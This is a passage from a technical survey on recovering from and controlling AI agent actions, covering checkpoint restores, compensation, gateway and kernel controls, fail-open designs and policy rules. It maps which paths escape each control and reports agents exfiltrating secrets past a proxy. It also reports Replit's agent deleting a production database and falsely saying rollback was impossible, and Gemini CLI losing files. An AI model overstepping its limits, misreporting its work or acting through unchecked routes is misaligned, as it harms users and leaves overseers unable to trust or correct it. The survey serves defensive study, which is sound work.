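Those references work for ordinary programs because a retry sends the same request again. A language model rewrites the request each time and may give it a new reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint, a snapshot of its state from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again under a different reference, the bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

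A test of whether restoring an agent to a checkpoint duplicates its actions used Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, and simulated services. All ten restored runs duplicated an action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Each checkpoint came just before the irreversible action, so the test shows that restoring can reliably cause duplicates, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

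User complaints suggest that the problem is fairly common. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 major agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and duplicate charges. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions that the agent has already used. If a manager approves one deletion, a checkpoint from just before the deletion still contains the approval. A service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted the same approval again in both trials. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. The list has to stay outside the state that the operator restores, or the restore would erase it.

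ACRFence, their proposed remedy, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, it would compare each new call with the log:

- If the calls differ only in details such as the time or the reference, ACRFence returns the recorded result and doesn't run the call.
- If the amount, the recipient or another sign of intent has changed, it blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier one. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
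- If the call would reuse a spent credential, it tells the agent before the attempt.

ACRFence would use a small language model to make the comparison, so that operators wouldn't have to describe each tool's fields by hand. That would make it a learned guard, and its error rate is unknown because Zheng and colleagues had designed it but not yet built it. For refunds, the shop could get most of the benefit from ordinary code. If the gateway creates the reference from the order number and the returned item, a retry will carry the same reference however the agent words its request.

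### Sagas and compensation

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for database jobs that take a long time. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, but a long one can hold up everybody else who needs the same data. A saga splits the job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensation, an action that offsets it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the transactions as `T` and the compensations as `C`:

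```
planned:       T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅
if T₄ fails:   T₁, T₂, T₃, then C₃, C₂, C₁
```

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a train, and the next booking fails, it cancels the train first and the flight last.

A saga guarantees less than a transaction. Other people can see the half-finished job and act on it, cancelling may incur a fee, and a compensation can itself fail. Sagas also suit fixed workflows better than agents, because a programmer who knows every step can plan how to undo them. When an agent chooses its own steps, the harness has to log them and use the log to work out the reverse sequence.

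### Holding effects back

Some effects are easier to delay than to offset. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's external effects in a queue until it has checked the whole task. If the task passes, the system releases the effects it has approved; otherwise, it releases none. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a related rule, under which a run takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions. If it doesn't, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever the run has already done.

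The shop could hold the agent's emails in an outbox until the payment provider confirms the refund. If staff notice an error in the meantime, they don't have to write a correction.

Delaying an action makes the customer wait longer, and the agent can't use the result until the action runs. For example, it can't read the confirmation for a refund that is still in the queue. Delay therefore works better for the last step of a task, such as sending an email, than for steps in the middle.

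### Who chooses the undo step

Several research systems automate part of the recovery. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) and *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) take over after a failure. Before an action runs, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) looks for a way to undo it. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses agents to repair cloud services and a separate agent to reverse repairs that make things worse.

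| System | Who chooses the undo step | When |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | While building the workflow, before any step runs |
| POLAR | Fixed code, using a table that a person wrote | Before each call that changes something |
| RAC | The developer or toolmaker, or a model if neither has named one | Fixed code runs it after retries and alternatives fail |
| STRATUS | An undo agent, using a list of past actions | When a repair leaves the service in a worse state |
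| DART | Fixed code, within limits that a person reviewed | After a failure that the software can detect |

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log outside the model so that a new plan can't rewrite them. They tested it in March 2025 on four scheduling problems. In one, a traffic jam disrupts a plan to collect wedding guests from an airport. Without SagaLLM, DeepSeek R1 told a driver to set off for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there by 12:40. The paper reports only individual cases, using models that are now old, and gives no success rates.

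**RAC**, by Perera and colleagues, logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative. If neither works, fixed code uses the log to run a compensating action for each completed call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", starting with the latest. It then tells the agent what happened. Developers can declare these pairs, but in most of the tests a model inferred them.

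In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. They also found that leaving recovery to a planner can be dangerous. In a test without spending limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. If the bookings had been real, each compensation could have cancelled one needlessly.

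By default, RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. This prevents harmless operations, such as printing a message, from raising errors. The default is risky because sending an email has no compensating tool either, so RAC could report a complete rollback while the customer still has the wrong message. The shop should list its irreversible tools itself.

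According to Kang and colleagues, STRATUS takes a checkpoint before each group of repair actions and measures how severe the fault is. If the repair makes the fault worse, an undo agent reverses the actions. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks. This result counts successful repairs, not the damage left by failed ones. Cloud services also suit this approach, because an agent can often change a setting back.

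**DART.** Restoring one part of a task can make it inconsistent with work that depended on it. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant that reads three people's calendars, picks a time and sends invitations, but the calendar data turns out to be stale. The software can restore the calendar step and run it again, but the invitations still name the original time, which may not be available in the new run.

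DART allows such a restore only if it can identify the part that failed, no finished work has used that part's output since the checkpoint, and the restore would not go back past an irreversible effect. In 47 recovery decisions, it allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. An audit found no unsafe restores and no needless blocks. With only 35 restores, though, the true rate of unsafe ones could be as high as about 8%. People had to define the safe restore points, and DART reacts only to failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout.

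When DART blocks a restore, it reruns the whole task. This is safe only if the rerun has no further outside effects, although Yang and colleagues call it always safe but wasteful. If the shop's agent has already paid a refund, rerunning the task could pay it twice.

**POLAR.** Before a call runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step:

```
exact undo                       w
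undo that works on a condition   w if the condition holds, otherwise 0
compensation                     w × (1 − loss)
no undo                          0

score of the sequence = the lowest score of any step
```

Here `w` is how confident the table's author is in the entry, from 0 to 1, and `loss` is the share that compensation can't recover. POLAR refuses any call that scores below 0.80. If the shop set `w` to 0.95 and `loss` to 0.2 for refunds, every refund would score 0.76 and POLAR would refuse it.

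Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of customer service, with 150 runs for each combination. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so some of the refusals behind these losses may have been useful. But a support desk often has to do things it can't fully undo, and it would make more sense for the shop to send such calls to a person than to refuse them all.

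### A refund error from start to finish

Suppose the support agent misreads a courier's notice at 09:05 and saves a note that all the courier's parcels are lost. By 11:00, it has marked 40 orders as lost, refunded 12 customers $60 each, and emailed those customers. Every refund is below the shop's $100 limit, and the total of $720 is within the daily cap.

A shift manager stops the agent and revokes its keys. The traces lead staff to the note and to three later summaries that repeat it, so they restore the agent's memory to 09:04. Two of the 12 parcels really are lost, which leaves ten refunds to recover:

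| What the agent did | Recovery | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Marked 40 orders as lost | Restore the database to 09:04, reapply the genuine changes made since, and mark the two lost parcels again | Any action the warehouse has already taken |
| Paid ten wrong refunds | Ask the customers to pay the money back; eight do | $120 that the shop writes off |
| Sent ten wrong emails | Send ten corrections | Customers who have already bought a kettle elsewhere |

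The restored database no longer lists any of the 12 refunds, although the payment provider has paid them all. If the agent resumed now, its limit for each order would reset, and it could refund the same customers again. Staff therefore have to copy the refunds from the provider's list into the database before the agent resumes.

The corrections should go out before the requests for payment. An unexplained charge of $60 would look like a mistake or fraud, and some customers would dispute it with their bank. The shop may also decide that $60 is worth less than a customer's goodwill and let some of the refunds stand.

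Staff then compare the orders with the courier's tracking data and the refunds with the provider's list. They run the courier's notice through the agent on a test system, because an agent with a clean memory may misread the same notice again. If it does, they need to change its instructions or add a rule before putting it back into service. For the first day after that, a person approves every refund.

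### Should an agent repair its own damage?

Vanlightly is doubtful, because the mistake that caused the damage can also make the repair fail. In one of his examples, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, and they were lost. When the user asked the agent to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder it had never created. Vanlightly also notes that Replit's agent, after deleting a production database, wrongly told the owner that a rollback was impossible.

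The test results mostly support him. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no agent's response removed all of the faulty state. Perera and colleagues gave an ordinary agent recovery instructions and tested it on three problems with unexpected failures. It solved one of them in all three runs and never solved the other two, while RAC failed only one of its nine runs. The gap narrowed with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, with which the ordinary agent also solved the second problem every time.

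There are good reasons to let an agent attempt repairs. It is available at any hour, and many repairs are trivial, such as correcting a ticket's category. STRATUS shows that agents can undo harmful changes in at least one field. But its undo agent works from a list of executed actions, and a measurement of the service determines whether to reverse them, so neither depends on the repairing agent's account of what it did.

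If a snapshot covers everything that a repair could touch, a failed attempt does little harm, so the agent can reasonably try. Repairs that involve payments or messages need the same checks as any other action, because a repair that made ten wrong charges would be a second incident. The shop could start a new copy of the agent from the trusted state and give it read-only access to the payment provider's list. This copy could work out which customers to contact and draft the corrections for a person to approve. The original agent shouldn't do this work, since its context may still contain the false note or a stranger's instructions.

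## Whether every action passes a control point

A control point can enforce a rule only on the actions that pass through it. The shop's gateway can hold every $105 refund sent through it, but it can't hold refunds sent another way if the agent can reach the payment service without it. This is why Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access. Most products for controlling agents check only some kinds of traffic, so how much of an agent's behaviour they cover depends largely on where the operator installs them.

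### Where a control can sit

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) groups existing controls by position. A gateway sits on the network between the harness and its tools. A check in the harness runs when the model proposes a call. A policy engine inside the agent's process runs just before the code carries out the call. A kernel control, such as ActPlane, works inside the operating system.

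| Position | What the control can inspect | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Full text of the requests that pass through it | Anything that takes another route |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and conversation | What a command does once it has started |
| Agent's process | Exact values of the arguments | Tool name and conversation |
| Kernel | Files, programs and network addresses | Which tool call caused the event, and the content of the data |

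A control in the kernel can check more actions than a gateway can, but it has less information about each one. If the support agent emails the order list to a stranger, a gateway can read the recipient and the text, while a kernel control detects only a connection to the mail service. A kernel control also records events from programs unrelated to the agent.

The lower control point has better information in some respects. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a guard that checks proposed calls with a sandbox, which sits lower. When an agent writes to a file, the guard has the path as the model wrote it, while the sandbox has the location the path actually leads to.

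Many rules need information the kernel lacks. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, sorted 1,361 policies from software projects by what a program would need in order to enforce them. About 45% concerned files, commands or connections that the kernel can check. Another 38% required reading a file's contents, and 17% concerned the agent's reasoning or style.

A control can also observe actions at points where it doesn't block them. Tallam argues that observing actions the control will allow is worth the overhead, because later decisions may depend on them. The shop's gateway could allow every order lookup and still use the record of those lookups when it checks an email.

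### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can lead to an effect. The paths fall into nine families, which include calls to tool servers, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, work passed to other agents and work scheduled for later. They then described eight ways to install controls and worked out, for each of the 120 combinations, whether the design would check the path:

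| Design | Checked | Blocked by other means | Depends on set-up | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| As above, with local tools also using the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
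| Engine in the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel control | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All these numbers come from analyzing the designs. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and any path that none of them thought of would be missing from every row. Some paths are also more common than others. A plain gateway covers only one of the 15 paths, but it would check every action of an agent that only calls remote tools.

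Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products and found that gateways were the most common and kernel controls the rarest. A gateway is easier to install, since a kernel control has to run on the same machine as the agent.

### What the tests measured

To test the designs, the researchers built each one with real software and had an agent harness carry out 15 actions. They replayed the actions from a script, without a model, so every run was the same. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, starting programs and connecting to the network.

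A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. They counted a refusal only if the sensor recorded no sign of the action. Before each run, they confirmed that the control refused a forbidden action, because a control that had started but wasn't yet working would have made the coverage look worse than it was.

| Design | Tool calls checked, of 7 | Other actions checked, of 8 | Other actions blocked |
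|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | Remote calls only | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway, with direct outbound traffic blocked | Remote calls only | 0 | 2 |
| As above, with local tools also using the gateway | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Harness checks, with or without a gateway | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine in the agent's process | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | 0 | 7 | 0 |

ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed one network action and all seven tool calls. According to the analysis, a control in the kernel could have checked the tool calls, but ActPlane had no hook that covered them. A hook is a point where the kernel hands an event to a checking program, and ActPlane's developers promise only to check events that reach a configured hook. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

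Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed their analysis for the types of action they tested. That claim is fair for the gateway and harness designs. For the kernel, the figure of 13 is an upper limit, and a real control may fall well short of it. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone.

The results seem to depend more on the check's position than on the harness. A plain gateway gave the same counts with a second harness, and most designs gave the same counts on two types of processor. But the tests measured only whether an action reached a check, where a badly written rule could still have allowed it.

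### What combinations add

Adding a gateway to the harness checks didn't increase the number of actions checked, because the harness was already checking every tool call. The gateway only gave the operator more detail, such as the request as it crossed the network. No combination of designs below the kernel can check five of the 15 paths. Each of the five comes from a different family: in-process work, started programs, network traffic, deferred work and protocol messages outside ordinary tool calls.

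"No added coverage" is slightly too strong, though. The analysis lists two paths as missed when the operator adds harness checks to a gateway, but the gateway might still check them, depending on its set-up. A combination can also block actions that it doesn't check. For example, harness checks alone miss direct network connections, but an operator can combine them with a design that blocks those connections.

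Harness checks and a kernel control complement each other better. On paper, they cover 14 of the 15 paths, and whether they cover the last one depends on the set-up. In the tests, the harness checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they should check 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination but did not run the two together.

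Combining controls can also reopen a route that one of them had closed. Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent tasks in a sandbox without network access. No attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required an upload. The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests for the agent. The uploads worked again, but the program checked where each request was going and not what it contained, and some attacks succeeded in sending out secrets.

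Checking the content helped, but the first version, which allowed all the harmless work, still let two attacks in the larger set get a secret out. A stricter version specified exactly what an upload could contain. In a small test, it blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless uploads because their formatting differed. A third version ignored formatting differences and handled all four runs correctly. These are small tests with one model, but Singh and Srinivasa judged the results by the files and messages that arrived, so a wrong entry in a control's log could not hide a leak.

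The shop could make the same mistake with its mail service. If the gateway checks only that an email's recipient is a customer, it will also let through an email that contains another customer's address.

### Approvals that hold only one action

An action can also bypass a check inside the harness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks, five of which let developers require approval before an action. All five held the action that needed approval but ran another action from the same step. Suppose the support agent proposes a $105 refund and, in the same step, an email that says the money is on its way. The refund waits for Ben's approval, but the email goes out. If Ben refuses the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

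Khan then ran live models on unmodified frameworks, and an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds all of a run's actions until the person decides. It stopped every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect goes through the gate. Khan uses the kernel to enforce this for network traffic, but other channels a malicious tool could use, such as shared files, need separate limits.

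The shop can get the same result for refunds by giving the proxy the only key that can issue them. The payment service will then reject any refund request that takes another route, so even a plain gateway, which covers one path of 15, can cover every refund. This works well for protecting remote services that require a key, but not for a coding agent that edits files on its own machine, where the operator needs a sandbox or a kernel control.

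### When the control plane fails

If every action depends on the control plane, the operator has to decide beforehand whether the system should refuse all actions when the control plane crashes (failing closed) or let them through unchecked (failing open). *Faramesh* (2026), a control plane for agents, refuses actions whenever its decision component crashes, times out or loses its connection. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a framework for robots that also fails closed, but warns that refusing every action can itself cause failures when timing is critical.

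Google, by contrast, plans to let requests through when one of its checks fails. On 12 June 2025, a policy change triggered faulty code in Service Control, the software that checks requests to Google's cloud against quotas. The new code lacked proper error handling, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions reports of problems at Spotify and Discord. According to a copy of Google's report published by Ventrata, a company affected by the outage, Google will redesign the service to fail open. That makes sense for quotas, because letting some customers exceed their limits for an hour does much less harm than cutting everyone off.

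The consequences are different for the support agent. Suppose the gateway fails for two hours of a ten-hour day in which the shop handles 200 tickets and refunds 5% of them. If the gateway fails closed, about 40 customers wait for an answer and two of them get their refunds late. If it fails open, those two refunds will probably be correct. But if the agent gets stuck and refunds $90 every minute, it could pay out $10,800 by the time the gateway recovers. The payment provider's cap of $2,000 a day would limit that loss, but there is no limit on the harm from a leaked order list.

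Attackers can exploit a system whether it fails open or closed. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), which concerns data pipelines, points out that someone who can make checks fail can halt a system that fails closed. If the system fails open, an attacker who can crash the gateway removes the control. For payments and customer data, risking an interruption is usually better than risking the loss of the control.

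The shop doesn't have to make one choice for every action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a control for robots, fails closed for ordinary actions but approves a few emergency ones in advance, such as stopping or asking for help. The shop could do something similar:

| Action | While the gateway is down |
|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Allow |
| Pass the ticket to a person | Allow |
| Send an email | Hold until the gateway recovers |
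| Issue a refund | Refuse, and add it to a list for staff |
| Revoke the agent's keys | Allow through a separate system |

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. The code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but met all its expected requirements in only 5.3%. AI agents worked out the requirements, and people reviewed them.

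Weng and colleagues found 1,697 gaps. In 146 of them, the code accepted a failed or invalid result or replaced it with a default. These 146 made up 44% of the cases in which the code conflicted with a requirement. They judged 23 of the 146 exploitable, and adding the missing requirement would have helped to stop the attack in only one of those 23.

### Old rules and spare copies

An operator can often avoid failing either open or closed by falling back on the last rules that worked. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages at the company, which carries traffic for many websites. One lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the other affected 28% of applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to keep the previous configuration if they can't read a new one. If the previous one is missing too, each system fails open or closed,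 whichever does less harm.

The shop could safely use yesterday's refund policy for two hours, but not yesterday's refund totals or list of revoked keys. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested what happens when an operator withdraws an agent's access and part of the system misses the update. In one test, one tool's control refused the agent's call while another's allowed it. In 20 longer runs with an incomplete update, agents made 344 further calls and caused 145 effects. When the update was complete, the system refused all 31 later calls.

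Spare copies of the control plane make outages rarer. If one gateway is down 0.1% of the time, it is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Two that fail independently would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. But if they load the same faulty policy, it can take both down at once. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause problems, which addresses that risk better than a third copy would.

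AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends running copies of the control plane in separate data-centre zones, saving each workflow's state, and practising recovery. It also recommends letting agents finish work in progress during a short outage. The guidance covers the software that assigns and coordinates work, so it doesn't settle whether an action should run without a policy decision. The support agent could finish drafting a reply while the coordinator is down, but a refund should still wait for the gateway's decision.

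The people who repair the control plane may depend on it too. Cloudflare's engineers reach its systems through the company's own security products, so an outage could lock them out. The company has built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised such procedures in April 2026. The shop's manager likewise needs a way to revoke the agent's keys without going through the gateway.

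### A test for claims of full coverage

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* claims coverage only for traffic through AWS's own gateways. A vendor's claim to check every action is much broader. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated" and discloses six paths that have no check.

A test that could settle such a claim would have five steps:

1. The vendor lists the actions and resources that the claim covers, every known route to them, and any routes that it leaves out.
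2. An independent tester tries allowed and forbidden actions on each route, in the customer's real set-up and with the agent's real credentials.
3. The tester compares the control's log with records from the kernel and the outside services. Every action must have a decision, and no refused action may have had an effect.
4. The tester stops the control and repeats the actions. No protected action should succeed.
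5. The tester repeats the exercise with slow connections, restarts and a copy of the control that has missed an update.

*ZeroGate* (2026), a study of faster checks for agents, recommends the fourth step. It says the test must include background workers, and operators must exclude uncovered routes from any claim of coverage. Running the control in a mode that only records what it would have blocked can help find missing routes, but can't show that the control stops anything. *ARACDE* (2026), a system for controlling access to databases, shows that the fifth step is practical. Its developers deliberately caused failures between the database and the policy engine and found none that let a forbidden request through.

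One protected action that takes effect without a decision disproves the claim. If the test finds no such action, that supports the claim only for the listed routes and the tested version, so the vendor would need to repeat the test after each major update. The work by Toyoda and colleagues comes close to carrying out the second and third steps for four paths, but nobody seems to have published the full test for a commercial product.

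A narrower claim is much easier to check. If the shop says only that every refund goes through its gateway, an auditor can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the gateway's log, then stop the gateway and confirm that the agent can no longer issue a refund.

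## Whether the rules can be written, and what they cost

A gateway that checks every refund needs a rule to check it against. The shop's owner may want the support agent to "refund fairly", but software can't test for fairness directly. Fairness depends on whether the item arrived broken, what staff promised on the phone and how the shop treated the last customer with the same complaint. Software can easily test "refund at most $100 per order", but that rule allows undeserved refunds below the limit and blocks a $140 refund that the owner would have approved.

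The owner can add conditions, such as no refund above the price paid or more than 30 days after delivery. Each condition stops some unfair refunds, but it will also wrongly deny a refund to somebody, such as a customer who was in hospital when the parcel came.

Even a rule that sounds exact can have two readings, and somebody has to choose one before software can enforce it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests controls on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated service desks where agents have tools and a written policy. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a booking. If every change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the changes made by an agent without controls broke the parts of the policy that the researchers had encoded. If one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced, the figure is 36.8%.

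### Exact and vague policies

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies by how precisely an organisation states them and how firmly the system enforces them. Hard enforcement uses deterministic software, while soft enforcement relies on a model and may fail. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, mentions five regions but describes four:

| Region | How it works | In the shop |
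|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Fixed code enforces an exact policy | The gateway holds refunds above $100 |
| Stochastic | A model enforces a vague policy | A learned guard judges whether a refund is fair |
| "Pretty Please" | A prompt asks the model to obey an exact policy | The agent's instructions mention the $100 limit |
| Semi-stochastic | A model does a complex job in small steps, and the system checks each step and repeats it if necessary | The agent drafts a reply one part at a time |

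Baracaldo considers only the "Pretty Please" region a mistake, because fixed code could have enforced the policy there. Instructions do reduce violations, though. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent that had not seen the policy broke it in over 98% of the episodes designed to test it. Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt still broke it in 14.8% of them, which would be far too many for a refund limit.

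The scheme helps an operator choose a type of control, but it doesn't measure how many real policies fall into each region. The borders between regions can also be unclear. For example, one of Baracaldo's examples treats removing social security numbers and names as an exact task for pattern matching. A pattern can find a number with a fixed format, but it can't reliably tell whether "Rose" refers to a customer or a flower.

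Exact policies can also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of one policy that stops an agent from sending emails and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact. Cedar would apply the refusal, which may be the opposite of what the organisation wanted.

### Who writes the rules

Writing rules by hand takes an engineer's time, and people can overlook violations. Yu and colleagues wrote nine rules for the retail desk to measure how often agents broke its policy. An audit showed that the rules missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. After the researchers added two rules, the measured violation rate under their own system rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

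Models can draft rules much more cheaply than engineers can. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, had agents translate 607 policies into its language for about $0.03 each, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer. Every translation compiled, but their tests of ActPlane showed that a rule that compiles can still be too narrow.

Yu and colleagues measured what goes wrong when a model drafts rules from a policy document. Their 26-billion-parameter model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. Simple checks against the list of tools found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. For example, "authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication, until the agent had authenticated the user. In a separate extraction without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and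 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model produced two of the same kinds of defect.

Some systems learn rules from past runs instead. *AgentGuardian* (2026) derives the permitted inputs and the permitted order of tool calls from an agent's traces. Such rules describe what agents have done, which may not be what the organisation wants. If the shop's agents often issued refunds without looking up the order, the learned rules would allow that. Sparse logs can also lead to overly permissive rules, according to earlier research cited in *VEPA* (2026). *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) tested models that infer access rules from logs and found them "too erratic" to use unsupervised.

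A model can also write a new policy for each task. *Sapien* (2026) works this way, and agents using it completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without any policy. Some generated policies were too strict, for instance because they omitted a tool the agent needed for reading. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues tested the version of Progent that generates its own policies. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account that the policy could require.

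In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules from tool descriptions, ordinary runs and past attacks, and an administrator reviews those that pass formal checks before they take effect. Such checks, like the one ActPlane's kernel applies to rules from agents, can confirm that a new rule preserves stated limits, but the administrator has to notice if the rule doesn't express what was intended. People approved many dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so relying on that review alone would be unwise.

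### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

A rule that cannot function is fairly easy to find. It is harder to find one that runs correctly and enforces something the organisation never meant. Yu and colleagues report three examples:

| Written policy | What the rule did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Refused payment requests when a bill was overdue | Would have refused 47 of 49 requests in successful runs |
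| Basic-economy flights cannot be modified | Also refused changes of cabin that kept the same flights | At least four wrong refusals in a sample of 15 |
| Create only the calendar events the user requested | Allowed an event if the user had asked for any change | Let an attacker's event through |

The researchers found the first error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent without controls. The replay flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. It did not flag the cabin rule, and it cannot detect rules that are too weak, because they refuse too few calls. The researchers' handwritten rules contained the same cabin error, so comparing the two sets of rules would not have revealed it either.

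Another method translates each rule back into ordinary language and compares it with the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this check found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 when the judge came from another model family. The faulty rules it missed had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. For example, "Refund damaged items within 30 days" might become "refund damaged items".

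*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that models can turn ambiguous policies into plausible but incorrect rules. Formal proofs don't solve this. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues proved that their engine applies its rules exactly as written, but they acknowledge that the proofs can't catch mistakes made when a model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Palumbo and colleagues likewise assume that the policy given to FORGE states what the user intended.

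### Reason Less, Verify More

Enforcing rules can make an agent more successful. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks, called gates, for τ²-bench's airline desk. Before an agent changes a booking, the gates compare the proposed call with the database. They ran all 50 airline tasks five times, with GPT-4o mini as the agent and another model as the customer. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a repeat experiment with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

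The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the true gain could plausibly be from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Both models are old by late 2026, so the gain may differ for current models.

Blocking a change can raise the success rate because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without gates, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The benchmark scores the final database, so one forbidden cancellation fails the task. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent can still finish correctly. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates passed it in all 16 runs, while agents without gates passed at most once in 16.

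In many of these tasks, the correct result may be to change nothing. When Yu and colleagues tested their own rules on the airline desk with Llama 3.3 70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the rules, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs left every booking unchanged. The rules would probably help less at a desk where most customers are entitled to what they ask for.

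The gates were uneven. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call:

| What the gate checks | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

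The baggage gate was deterministic and almost always wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement. In a test of five gates, it was the only one whose removal lowered success, but a 2-point drop is weak support for that claim.

A correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one task, the gates repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, and it failed all five runs. The gates also seem to have worsened GPT-5.2's results on three tasks. On the benchmark's retail desk, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected attempts. On another benchmark, a gate that checked for nonexistent tools never refused anything in 200 tasks.

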